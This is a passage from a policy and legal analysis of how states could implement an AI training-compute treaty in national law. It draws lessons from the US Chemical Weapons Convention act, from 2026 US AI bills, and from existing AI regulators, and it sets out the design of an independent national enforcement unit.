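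In a federal country, the government that signs the treaty may lack the power to legislate on everything it covers. Article VII tells each country to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", and the US Supreme Court read this as leaving open whether federal or state governments enforce the treaty. But other countries need not accept a province's inaction as an excuse, because the whole country is party to the treaty.

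Federations differ on whether a treaty expands the national parliament's powers. Australia's High Court lets the federal parliament pass laws to carry out treaties on subjects it could not otherwise regulate. Canada's parliament gains no such power from a treaty, under a 1937 ruling by the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court. A Canadian AI law would have to rest on existing federal powers, such as criminal law, or on matching statutes in the provinces.

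### Prohibited acts and the lesson of *Bond*

The 1998 act closely follows the treaty's wording. It makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, transfer, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to help someone else do so. A chemical weapon includes any toxic chemical not intended for a permitted purpose, and a toxic chemical is any that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. These definitions worked well enough in a treaty between governments, but in a criminal statute they covered many common household chemicals.

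The Supreme Court faced this problem in the case of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. After learning in 2006 that her husband had fathered her closest friend's child, Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer and bought another toxic chemical on Amazon. She spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob at least 24 times, hoping to give the friend a rash. The friend suffered one minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and with possessing and using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

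The appeals court upheld the conviction. It relied on *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), in which the Supreme Court had said that if a treaty is valid, a statute that carries it out is indisputably valid too. Bond argued that this would let Congress regulate any subject once the president had ratified a treaty on it.

The Supreme Court avoided that question and reversed the conviction by reading the statute narrowly. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that American law leaves local crime mainly to the states, and that courts should see a clear indication from Congress before reading a federal statute as intruding on that role. The statute's broad definition of "chemical weapon" was not clear enough. On the government's reading, a parent who considered poisoning the family goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of a serious federal offence.

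The ruling left the government free to prosecute terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering. The Congressional Research Service notes in its report *Bond v. United States* that three concurring justices would have gone further and ruled that the treaty power could not support Bond's punishment at all. It adds that the court did not consider whether Congress could have relied on its power over interstate commerce.

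*Bond* shows the risk of copying a treaty's definitions into a criminal law. If an AI statute prohibited any research that could make AI more capable, a court might narrow it in ways the drafter could not predict. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is much safer because nobody reaches it by accident on a home computer. An American drafter should also cite the commerce power, which probably covers developers that buy chips and sell services across state lines.

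The drafter must also state which conduct abroad the law covers. The Supreme Court noted in *Bond* that it presumes federal statutes do not apply abroad unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The 1998 act meets this test by covering Americans who commit the crime abroad, anyone who commits it against an American abroad, and attacks on US government property anywhere.

### Licences, declarations and documents

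The 1998 act has no licensing system. It bans weapons, permits peaceful uses and exempts people whom the law or a US official has authorised. An AI treaty that allows some training runs and forbids others would need licences, because the unit has to decide before the run begins. The law should define who needs a licence, what the application must contain, the grounds for refusal and the time limit for a decision. Without a time limit, a slow unit could stop a lawful project without making a decision that the developer could appeal.

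The act is more useful as a model for declarations. Regulations under it must require anyone who produces, processes, consumes, imports or exports a covered chemical to keep records, open them to officials and submit reports. The government may ask only for the minimum the OPCW needs, and should avoid asking for what another agency already collects. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, and substances with less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical are exempt from reports and routine inspections.

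An AI law could set its threshold by number of chips, such as the computing capacity of 16 H100s in the coalition draft. It should let the unit demand documents from more than just developers, because a chip distributor, landlord or electricity supplier may hold the best evidence of an undeclared cluster, and none of these trains models or needs a licence.

### Entering premises and hosting foreign inspectors

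Under the 1998 act, an OPCW inspector may enter an American factory only with the US National Authority's authorisation and after written notice to the owner. For a routine inspection, the notice must go out within six hours of the OPCW's notification, or as soon as possible afterwards.

The government must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The next step depends on the type of inspection, and the same rules still stand in the U.S. Code's *Title 22*:

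| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Checking declarations at a site that must report | Investigating another state's suspicion |
| Warrant if the owner refuses | Administrative | Criminal |
| What the government must show a judge | The site falls under the treaty, and the inspection follows its selection rules and the act's limits | Probable cause to believe that someone has broken or is breaking the act |

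The judge must promptly issue a warrant for a routine inspection if the government's affidavit is complete, even if nobody suspects the owner of wrongdoing. This rule follows *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), in which the Supreme Court required workplace safety inspectors to get warrants but let them rely on a neutral inspection plan instead of evidence of a violation. The 1998 act also limits the burden on industry. Most plants can receive no more than one routine inspection per calendar year, and the whole country can receive no more than 20 for the less dangerous groups of chemicals.

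The higher standard for challenge inspections can be hard to meet when the requesting state learned of a secret site from a spy or satellite and is unwilling to show an American judge its evidence. The convention lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it grants access, but this means an inspection might fail in court. An AI law can reduce the problem by letting judges examine secret evidence in closed hearings. It can also subject every declared data centre to routine inspection, so that the unit needs evidence of a crime only for undeclared sites.

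Once a judge has issued a warrant, anyone who wilfully blocks the inspection commits an offence. An FBI agent must accompany every OPCW team, while employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not. A factory owner therefore has less reason to fear that a treaty inspection will become a search for unrelated violations. An AI law could likewise bar tax and immigration officials from accompanying inspectors.

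The act also bars anyone from sending samples to a laboratory outside the United States, although the convention allows inspectors to use approved laboratories elsewhere. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a sample would be a copy of a training log or of part of a model. A ban on taking such copies abroad would be easier to defend if the law guaranteed inspectors the right to analyse them on site with their own tools.

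### The president's power to refuse

One sentence in the 1998 act lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility after determining that the inspection could endanger national security. The provision remains in Title 22 of the U.S. Code.

The convention contains no matching right. Its Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours of the request, but the inspected state cannot do so alone. A presidential refusal could therefore be lawful under American law and still breach the convention. It would also give other governments an excuse to refuse inspections.

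The same clause would do more damage in an AI law. Most chemical plants hold no military secrets, but the most advanced AI models have obvious military uses, so a president could plausibly cite national security to refuse inspection of almost any large data centre. Inspections would be easiest to refuse at the sites where they matter most. If a legislature insists on such a clause, it could at least require the head of government to decide personally, give reasons to a parliamentary committee and offer inspectors another way to check compliance. Managed access, which lets inspectors check a site while unrelated secrets stay covered, would usually be better than refusal.

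### Penalties, seizure and shutdown

Anyone who makes or uses a chemical weapon in breach of the act can go to prison for any number of years, and faces life imprisonment or the death penalty if someone dies. The penalties for obstructing the system are much lower. A person who blocks an inspection owes up to $25,000 for each day, and one who fails to keep or submit records owes up to $5,000 per violation. Anyone who does either knowingly can also go to prison for up to a year.

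These fines would do little to deter an AI developer. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a cluster of 10,000 costs around $312 million, and it could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. If the owner kept inspectors out for all 29 days, the maximum civil penalty at the 1998 rate would be $725,000, less than 0.25% of the price of the chips. An AI law should tie the fine to a company's worldwide turnover, as the EU's AI Act does.

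Under the 1998 act, a federal court can order someone to stop an offence, and a convicted person forfeits the property they used to commit it. A training run may be over in weeks, so a national unit can't wait for a conviction. It needs the power to order an immediate pause, which a judge then confirms or cancels within a few days. The law should also cover copies of the model, because if officials seize the chips after training, the developer may still have the finished model on a hard drive elsewhere.

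### Rights of those inspected

Judges in Europe would also ask whether the unit's measures were proportionate, meaning suited to their aim, no heavier than necessary and not excessive for what they achieve. In practice, the unit should request documents before entering a building, and enter the building before shutting anything down, unless waiting would defeat the purpose. The 1998 act has no general proportionality clause, but it sets specific limits to the same end, such as visits at reasonable times and as few accompanying officials as possible.

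The act protects trade secrets by keeping financial, pricing, personnel, research and patent data out of inspections unless the convention requires that data. Confidential business information is exempt from public requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and an official who wilfully leaks it can go to prison for up to five years. Before publishing such information in the national interest, the government must normally give the company 30 days' notice and hear its objections.

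An AI law can't copy the exemption for research data, because a developer's research records often contain the evidence. Training logs, for example, record how much compute a run used. The law should instead limit inspectors to the information they need to verify a stated duty, so that they can check the length of a training run without reading the recipe for the training data.

The U.S. Code's *Civil liability of United States* also lets a property owner, such as a company, sue the US government if an OPCW inspector or federal official takes its property without just compensation. The owner must first make a credible case that inspectors took or disclosed proprietary information without permission, and the government then has to disprove it. Shifting the burden is fair because a company can seldom trace a leak inside an international organisation. The owner must give notice a year before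 suing in the Court of Federal Claims, and the National Authority seeks redress through diplomacy in the meantime.

If the United States loses such a case, it must impose sanctions for at least ten years on the foreign inspector responsible. The act also bars some people involved in leaks from entering the country, along with their spouses and minor children. This looks excessive, and similar clauses in an AI law might deter good engineers from becoming inspectors.

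Before it fines anyone for obstruction or poor records, the government must offer a hearing before an administrative law judge, who considers the gravity of the violation, the ability to pay and any past offences. The company has 15 days to request the hearing, and 30 days after the final order to appeal to a federal appeals court. An AI law could use the same process for fines. A pause order would need a faster process, and it should stay in force during the appeal because the developer could otherwise finish the run before the court ruled.

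### Research and publication

The Chemical Weapons Convention mainly restricts what people make and do with chemicals. The coalition draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, which is much harder to reconcile with freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They defend it partly as less intrusive than monitoring ordinary home computers, which they consider morally undesirable. If algorithms kept improving, those computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous. They also expect the restrictions to affect few people, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills for this research.

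American limits on publishing nuclear research have been cited as a precedent for banning the publication of AI training methods, but the precedent is shaky. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. An American ban on publishing training methods would therefore face a serious challenge. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government would have to show that its law was clear and that the restriction was necessary in a democratic society.

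A narrow rule would be more likely to survive a court challenge. It could list the restricted methods and exempt safety research and general discussion. Researchers should be able to ask the unit in advance whether a paper is lawful and get an answer within a fixed time. The unit should have to persuade a judge before it can stop a publication. Even with a narrow rule, rivals could use the public list of forbidden methods to learn which ones are worth pursuing.

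### The risk of authoritarian abuse

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". The treaty would concentrate AI chips in known places, monitor training runs and keep track of researchers. A government could use the same tools to deny computing power to an opposition newspaper or harass a scientist who criticised it, and could describe either act as treaty enforcement.

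Their main reply is that the alternative is worse. A company that built a superintelligence it controlled might leave perhaps one to ten people in command of the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. They add that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and controls exports. The first argument will persuade readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty, but those who doubt this have less reason to accept the new powers. The second argument is weak because existing surveillance does little to justify more.

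They propose multilateral controls, narrow authority and transparency as safeguards. Multilateral controls would do little for the scientist in the example, because foreign inspectors look for hidden chips and neither leading power in the coalition would have much reason to protect the other's dissidents.

Narrow authority would help more if the statute defined it concretely. It could forbid the unit from sharing its register of researchers with the police or intelligence services except in a case under the act, set a date for deleting old entries, and make misuse a crime. The statute could also expire after five years unless parliament renewed it.

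National laws could follow the transparency rules in the 1998 act, which requires the president to report to Congress every year on the number and cost of inspections, the companies that declared chemicals, claims of stolen trade secrets and any misconduct by inspectors. None of these safeguards works in a country where the courts and parliament obey the government. A treaty that includes such countries carries the risk that their governments will abuse its domestic powers, so it should give them no more data about people than verification needs.

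### Whistleblowers

Inspectors are unlikely to find a secret training run without help. Scher and colleagues rely on whistleblowers to reveal hidden chips and forbidden research, but an engineer who might lose a job or go to prison has good reason to stay silent.

The 1998 act does not protect whistleblowers. Its ban on disclosing business secrets has exceptions for law enforcement, congressional committees and the OPCW, but none for an official who believes that the unit is covering up a violation. General federal whistleblower law fills part of this gap. The EU's AI Act goes further by applying a 2019 directive that bans retaliation against people who report breaches. An employer that dismisses such a person must prove that it had another reason.

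An AI treaty also needs a way to report breaches directly to the global body, in case the government is breaking the rules itself. Telling a foreign organisation about a secret state project would be espionage in many countries. Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli technician who told a British newspaper about his country's nuclear weapons in 1986, served 18 years in prison. The implementing law would have to state that reporting a suspected breach to the global body is not a crime, even if the report contains official secrets. Governments will resist this clause more than most others, but it is one of the few that would help against a state that deliberately cheats.

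### The American bills of late 2026

Three American proposals show which of these powers legislators are willing to consider without a treaty. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
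|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developer needs approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
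| Limits on pace of development | No direct limits | No direct limits | Regulator can require limits on growth in capabilities or on inputs |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a licensing law, but its licence applies to release. A treaty that limits training compute needs a licence before training starts. The SAFE AI Act would cover that stage, since its limits on "inputs" could presumably include compute. Its evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the Act's outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor.

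The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The government could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. That delay is long for a domestic bill and would be worse for a treaty, because duties towards other states would probably apply long before the unit could enforce them.

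Federalism has already changed these bills. A draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The first FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, still aimed for uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, none of the three proposals overrode stronger state laws. That may make a bill easier to pass, but a developer could then face both a federal regulator and a stricter state one. A treaty partner would need to know which regulator represented the country.

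All three proposals focus on models and their developers. An American unit enforcing a compute treaty would also need a register of chips and a legal basis for foreign inspectors, which a purely domestic law has little need for. Placing evaluators inside companies could also raise a constitutional question. The 1998 act forbids the government to make people waive constitutional rights in return for a contract or benefit. If Congress copied that clause, a developer might argue that the government could not make it give up its right to demand a warrant in exchange for permission to release a model.

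### A drafter's checklist

The OPCW's guide to national implementation, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), arranges states' duties by theme instead of by treaty article. The OPCW expects to revise the guide as states find better practices. The list below also arranges duties by theme, for an AI treaty with limits on training compute. The gaps come from the precedents above.

| Clause | What it should settle | Usual gap |
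|---|---|---|
| Prohibited acts | Precise definitions, with thresholds that a minister can update | Wording copied from the treaty that covers trivial conduct |
| Who is bound | People, companies, public agencies and the armed forces | No mention of the state's own projects |
| Reach abroad | Nationals, and companies under domestic control | Individuals only |
| Licences | Grounds for refusal and a deadline for decisions | Control at release, after training has finished |
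| Declarations and documents | Duties for chip sellers, landlords and cloud companies as well as developers | Developers only |
| Entry | Consent first, then a warrant, with a route for secret evidence | A standard of proof that blocks challenge inspections |
| Foreign inspectors | Right of entry, escorts, notice and on-site analysis | A broad national security refusal |
| Shutdown and seizure | Immediate pause orders with quick court review, covering copies of models | Seizure only after conviction |
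| Penalties | Fines that grow with turnover, and prison for deliberate offences | Flat fines that a large company can ignore |
| Trade secrets and compensation | Limits on use, penalties for leaks and a fair burden of proof | A blanket exemption for research data |
| Research and speech | A short list of restricted methods and a judge's approval before any ban on publication | Vague bans on whole fields |
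| Appeal | Separate routes for fines and urgent orders | Appeals that suspend a pause order |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from dismissal and prosecution, including for reports to the global body | No clause at all |
| Oversight | Annual public reports, limits on sharing data and an expiry date | Powers that outlast the treaty |

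## Organising the unit and protecting its independence

A national unit can have every power on the checklist and still fail if its director takes orders from a minister who favours a domestic AI company, or if nobody on its staff can understand a training log. A government setting up a unit has to choose its form, its place in the state and the guarantees that protect its independence. The examples below come from existing AI bodies and from treaties in other fields.

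### Task force, single agency or network

A task force suits the preparation for a treaty and is the quickest form to create, because a head of government can set one up without a statute. It is less suited to enforcing the treaty. Its members still depend on their home ministries for promotion, so they have a reason to defend those ministries' interests, and the next government can abolish it just as easily. Because the duty to license training runs has no end date, a government that starts with a task force should set a date for transferring its records and staff to a permanent body.

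A single standing agency keeps scarce experts together and gives companies and the global body one point of contact. Spain created one, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, in 2023, before the EU's AI Act had passed. Such an agency needs a statute, a budget and often a year or more of hiring. Its staff will know less about medicine or banking than the regulators in those fields. It is also easier to capture, because anyone who controls the director controls the whole system.

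In a network, a lead agency coordinates existing regulators. The United States enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention this way. The State Department is the National Authority, while the Commerce Department collects declarations from chemical companies and hosts inspectors at their plants. A network has experienced inspectors from the start. Problems arise when each regulator assumes that another is handling a case, or when two of them give a company contradictory orders. Some smaller regulators may have nobody who understands AI.

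The unit's form should depend on the treaty's duties. A limit on training compute applies to a small number of sites and requires the same skills at each, so a single agency fits it best. A rights treaty like the Framework Convention covers hospitals, police forces and banks, so a network of regulators with a lead agency makes more sense. The lead agency needs the authority to assign disputed cases and take over a case that a regulator has neglected. A state with both kinds of duty could have its compute agency lead the network.

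### Which ministry, if any

Security agencies have staff with clearances, protected computers and access to intelligence about hidden sites. A US executive order of June 2026 gave them the main role in a new voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. According to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark together, and the NSA will use it to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers can ask in advance how the NSA is likely to classify a model, but they cannot work out the classification themselves. In August the White House announced that it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps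 details under wraps*).

The secrecy of a security agency would be a serious handicap for a treaty unit, because other governments could not tell whether the unit applied the same threshold to everyone. Security agencies also develop and use AI, so a unit under their control would have to inspect its own colleagues.

A trade ministry knows the companies and in many countries already licenses exports of advanced chips, which gives it much of the data for a chip register. Its main job, however, is to help domestic firms sell. A digital ministry tends to have more technical staff, but it often runs the government's AI investment programme and promotes AI in public services, so a unit there might have to investigate its own minister's projects.

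The remaining option is a commission outside the ministries, with its own statute and budget and a duty to report to parliament. This gives the best protection against daily political pressure, but intelligence services may refuse to share secrets with the commission, and no minister will argue for its budget in cabinet. A private organisation would be too separate from government. It can test models under contract, but a state should not let it search buildings or fine people.

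An independent commission with a small security-cleared section seems the best choice for a treaty that limits training compute. Intelligence services can then pass on evidence of a hidden site without directing the commission's response.

### What Article 26 requires

Article 26 of the Framework Convention is the closest thing to an international rule on how to set up an AI oversight body, though it does not yet bind anyone. It requires parties to have independent, impartial and properly equipped oversight mechanisms. A party with several mechanisms must also help them cooperate where practicable, and must do the same for new mechanisms and existing human rights bodies.

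The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the convention is a guide to the text but not an authoritative interpretation of it. It describes independence as "a sufficient degree of distance from relevant actors" in the executive and the legislature, which could include oversight functions embedded within government bodies. Oversight bodies must have expertise in human rights as well as technology. A state may create a new body or extend the functions of existing ones, and the explanatory report mentions data protection authorities, equality bodies and national human rights institutions as likely to share the work.

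An office inside a ministry could therefore satisfy Article 26, provided that the minister cannot dictate its findings. This flexibility lets states with different legal systems join. But the article has no rules on who appoints the head of the body, how long that person serves, who can dismiss them or whether the body may publish without permission, so a government could claim to comply even if it can replace the head at any time.

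### Guarantees from torture prevention

The Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, in force since 2006, has much more detailed rules. Under it, an international body, the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, visits prisons, police cells and other places of detention. Each state must also have its own visiting body, called a national preventive mechanism, within a year of joining.

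| Guarantee | Framework Convention, Article 26 | Optional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Mechanisms act independently and impartially | Functional independence of the mechanism, and independence of its staff |
| Expertise | Necessary expertise | Professional knowledge, with efforts towards gender balance and minority representation |
| Resources | Necessary resources | Necessary resources |
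| Access | "Necessary powers", with no list | All places of detention, relevant information and private interviews, with a free choice of places and people |
| Contact with the international body | No provision | Right to contact the subcommittee, send it information and meet it |
| Protection of informants | No provision | No sanctions against anyone who gives the mechanism information |
| Response to findings | No provision | Authorities must examine recommendations and discuss them with the mechanism |

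The right of direct contact is the guarantee most worth copying. A preventive mechanism can write to the subcommittee without asking the foreign ministry, and the subcommittee can keep the exchange confidential. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a National Authority no such right. If a minister told an AI unit to leave a certain data centre alone, a right of direct contact would let the unit lawfully inform the global body as an institution, so that no employee had to risk becoming a whistleblower.

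The analogy with preventive mechanisms is limited because they visit and recommend but cannot punish, so a state gives up little by not interfering with them. A unit that can halt a training run has power over other people and must answer to courts and parliament for how it uses that power. The strongest guarantees of independence should therefore cover what the unit finds and whom it tells, while its orders stay open to appeal.

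Even detailed guarantees of independence can fail. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil issued a decree that dismissed the 11 experts of the country's preventive mechanism and made their posts unpaid. The Supreme Court struck down the changes in 2022, so the mechanism's independence depended on judges who were willing to defend it. France protects its mechanism through the terms on which its head, the Controller-General, serves. The Controller-General takes no instructions from any authority and serves a single six-year term, so has no reappointment to seek. A treaty could require similar terms for the head of every national unit.

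### How EU states set up their AI Act authorities

The AI Act gave the 27 EU member states until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. Each state needs at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market, and at least one notifying authority, which supervises the private bodies that certify some of those systems. One market surveillance authority must serve as the single point of contact. The Act requires these authorities to work independently and impartially. Every two years, each state must report to the European Commission on the authorities' funding and staff.

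Most states missed the deadline. The exact number depends on whether states with only an announcement or a draft law are counted as having met it, though neither step lets an authority impose fines. Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline and divided the work among three authorities. Italy's law followed in September 2025 and gave market surveillance to the national cybersecurity agency, which answers to the prime minister.

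*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that about a year after the deadline, states were still deciding how to structure and staff their authorities. A German draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for the national body.

States also chose different forms. Spain has a single specialised agency, which shares some sectors with other regulators. Germany's plan centres on the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy. Ireland designated 15 existing authorities in 2025, and its government then proposed a central AI office to coordinate them. It is too early to know which form leads to the best enforcement, because the EU has postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

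The postponement makes the delay less harmful, but the EU AI Act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. In a country without a working authority, nobody can fine a company for breaking them. A treaty should therefore require each country to prove it has a working unit, by showing named staff and a budget, before companies' duties begin.

The EU also divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. National authorities generally supervise high-risk AI systems, and the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. If a German firm built recruitment software on an OpenAI model, a national authority would check the software and the AI Office would check the model. If OpenAI built the software itself, the AI Office would generally supervise both, under a change the EU made in 2026.

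The change removes one handover between authorities. The AI Office can fine a company that refuses to cooperate, but it still needs national officials for physical coercion, such as forcing a door. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that AI agents make the division of responsibility harder to apply, because harm can arise from the interaction of a model, outside tools and the setting in which a customer uses them. If several firms supplied the parts, the evidence may be spread across several authorities. A national unit under an AI treaty would face the same difficulty with foreign authorities, so the treaty should settle who leads cross-border investigations.

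### Four existing national bodies

No government created any of these four bodies to enforce a treaty:

| Body | Mandate | Can it compel companies? | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Test advanced models and research safeguards | No | Science and technology minister |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Test models for national security risks, develop voluntary standards, promote US interests abroad | No | Commerce Department, and informally the White House |
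| US Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate federal AI policy | No announced powers of its own | President and White House chief of staff |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulate online content, data and public AI services | Yes | Communist Party leadership and the State Council |

The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has deep technical expertise but still relies on developers' consent, as the Frontier AI Taskforce did. A developer that dislikes its findings can refuse to share the next model.

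CAISSI is in a weaker position. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026, and was renamed after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The center works through voluntary agreements, including ones signed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would write the center's duties into law but still rely on voluntary agreements.

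*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, describes how the center lost much of its independence without any change in the law. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The center stopped publishing its safety assessments of certain AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Two unnamed former officials told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report of plans to transfer three senior officials there.

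Some people welcome this closeness because it could bring the center more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. The critics have the better argument for a treaty unit, because other governments would need to rely on its findings and could not if a president's staff might have edited them. None of these changes needed a vote in Congress, which is a good reason to put the director's term and the right to publish in the statute.

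President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the other members come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump had not specified its powers when he announced it, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted. Like a typical task force, it does not acquire the powers of its members' agencies. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can take companies to court for deceiving consumers, but the Force does not gain that power by having the commission's chairman as a member.

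A few days earlier, leading AI companies had signed at the White House a voluntary agreement on safety controls. Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding", according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

The Cyberspace Administration of China is the only one of the four with strong legal powers. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. By the end of 2024, the administration had registered 302 services. It can demand changes or suspend a service, and its review covers political content as well as safety. The same office serves the Communist Party's cyberspace commission, which Xi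 Jinping chairs. The administration would probably enforce a treaty limit firmly on private companies for as long as the leadership supported the treaty, but it could not object if the leadership decided to cheat.

### Staff and pay

Few people can judge how a developer trained an advanced model, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do. The EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, short of its target of 140. These included lawyers, economists and policy analysts as well as engineers, and some worked in units with little connection to enforcement, such as one for AI that benefits society. Gardhouse and colleagues think the office is probably understaffed and its pay uncompetitive. They also blame slow recruitment, administrative rules and pressure to balance nationalities. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models proposed 100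 people for the AI safety unit alone and 200 for implementing the whole AI Act. For comparison, the non-profit METR employs about 30 people to evaluate a much narrower set of risks.

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the budget would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computers. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the center in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

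Higher pay is the obvious remedy. The British institute adds a technical allowance to civil service salaries and has advertised posts at up to £145,000, still well below what a leading developer pays. An implementing law could exempt a limited number of technical posts from the normal pay scale and let the unit hire for fixed terms without a year-long hiring process.

A unit also needs fewer AI researchers than one might expect, because electrical engineers can judge whether a building's power use matches its declared chips, and accountants and customs officers can trace chip sales. Small states could share a team for model evaluations, as long as each state keeps enough expertise to question the team's results.

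### Conflicts of interest

Almost anyone qualified to evaluate an advanced model has worked for an AI company, hopes to work for one or owns shares in one. A ban on hiring from the industry would leave the unit without experts. A more practical policy would require staff to sell their AI shares and keep them off cases about a former employer for two years. It would also make senior officials wait a year after leaving before they join a company they supervised. The unit should pay them during that year, or few will accept the job. Inspectors who spend years at one site can also grow too friendly with the people they check. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long limited its resident inspectors to seven years at a plant.

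Contractors can bring their own conflicts of interest. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they have chosen. Government bodies also use commercial partners. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry-risk benchmark and the first from its partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which develops its own advanced models, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. A treaty unit would need to disclose such a link and have someone else check the work, although the link does not show that anything is wrong with the benchmark.

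The unit should choose the evaluators itself and pay them from a levy on developers. Parliament should set the levy in advance, because a unit that earned a fee for each licence it granted would have a reason to grant more.

The hardest conflict of interest to manage arises when a body's mandate is both to promote and to police an industry. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The center's focus areas in March, as NIST (2026) presented them to its advisers, began with spreading AI through the American economy and shaping international conditions in favour of American AI. Officials with this mandate could not credibly enforce a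 treaty against American companies, since the treaty would be the kind of foreign constraint they are supposed to resist.

Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, requires each state to separate its nuclear regulator effectively from any body that promotes nuclear energy. Japan joined the convention, but its safety agency remained part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a parliamentary inquiry found that the industry had captured its regulators, and in 2012 Japan moved regulation to a new authority attached to the environment ministry. An AI treaty should likewise require each state to separate its unit effectively from any body that promotes AI, with separate offices and budgets. It should also let the global body check where each unit sits in government and who gives it orders.

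### A sample organisation

The following design is for a medium-sized country under a treaty that covers both training compute and human rights. It assumes 100 staff, the number in the German draft law. Five of them handle personnel, finance and computer security, and the rest work in five divisions:

| Division | Staff | Work | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 20 | Licences, warrants, orders and court cases | Director |
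| Inspection | 25 | Checks of declarations and visits to sites | Director |
| Technical evaluation | 30 | Tests of models and estimates of training compute | Director, with a right to record disagreement in writing |
| Rights review | 15 | Effects on people's rights, and contact with equality and data protection bodies | Director for daily work, commission for findings |
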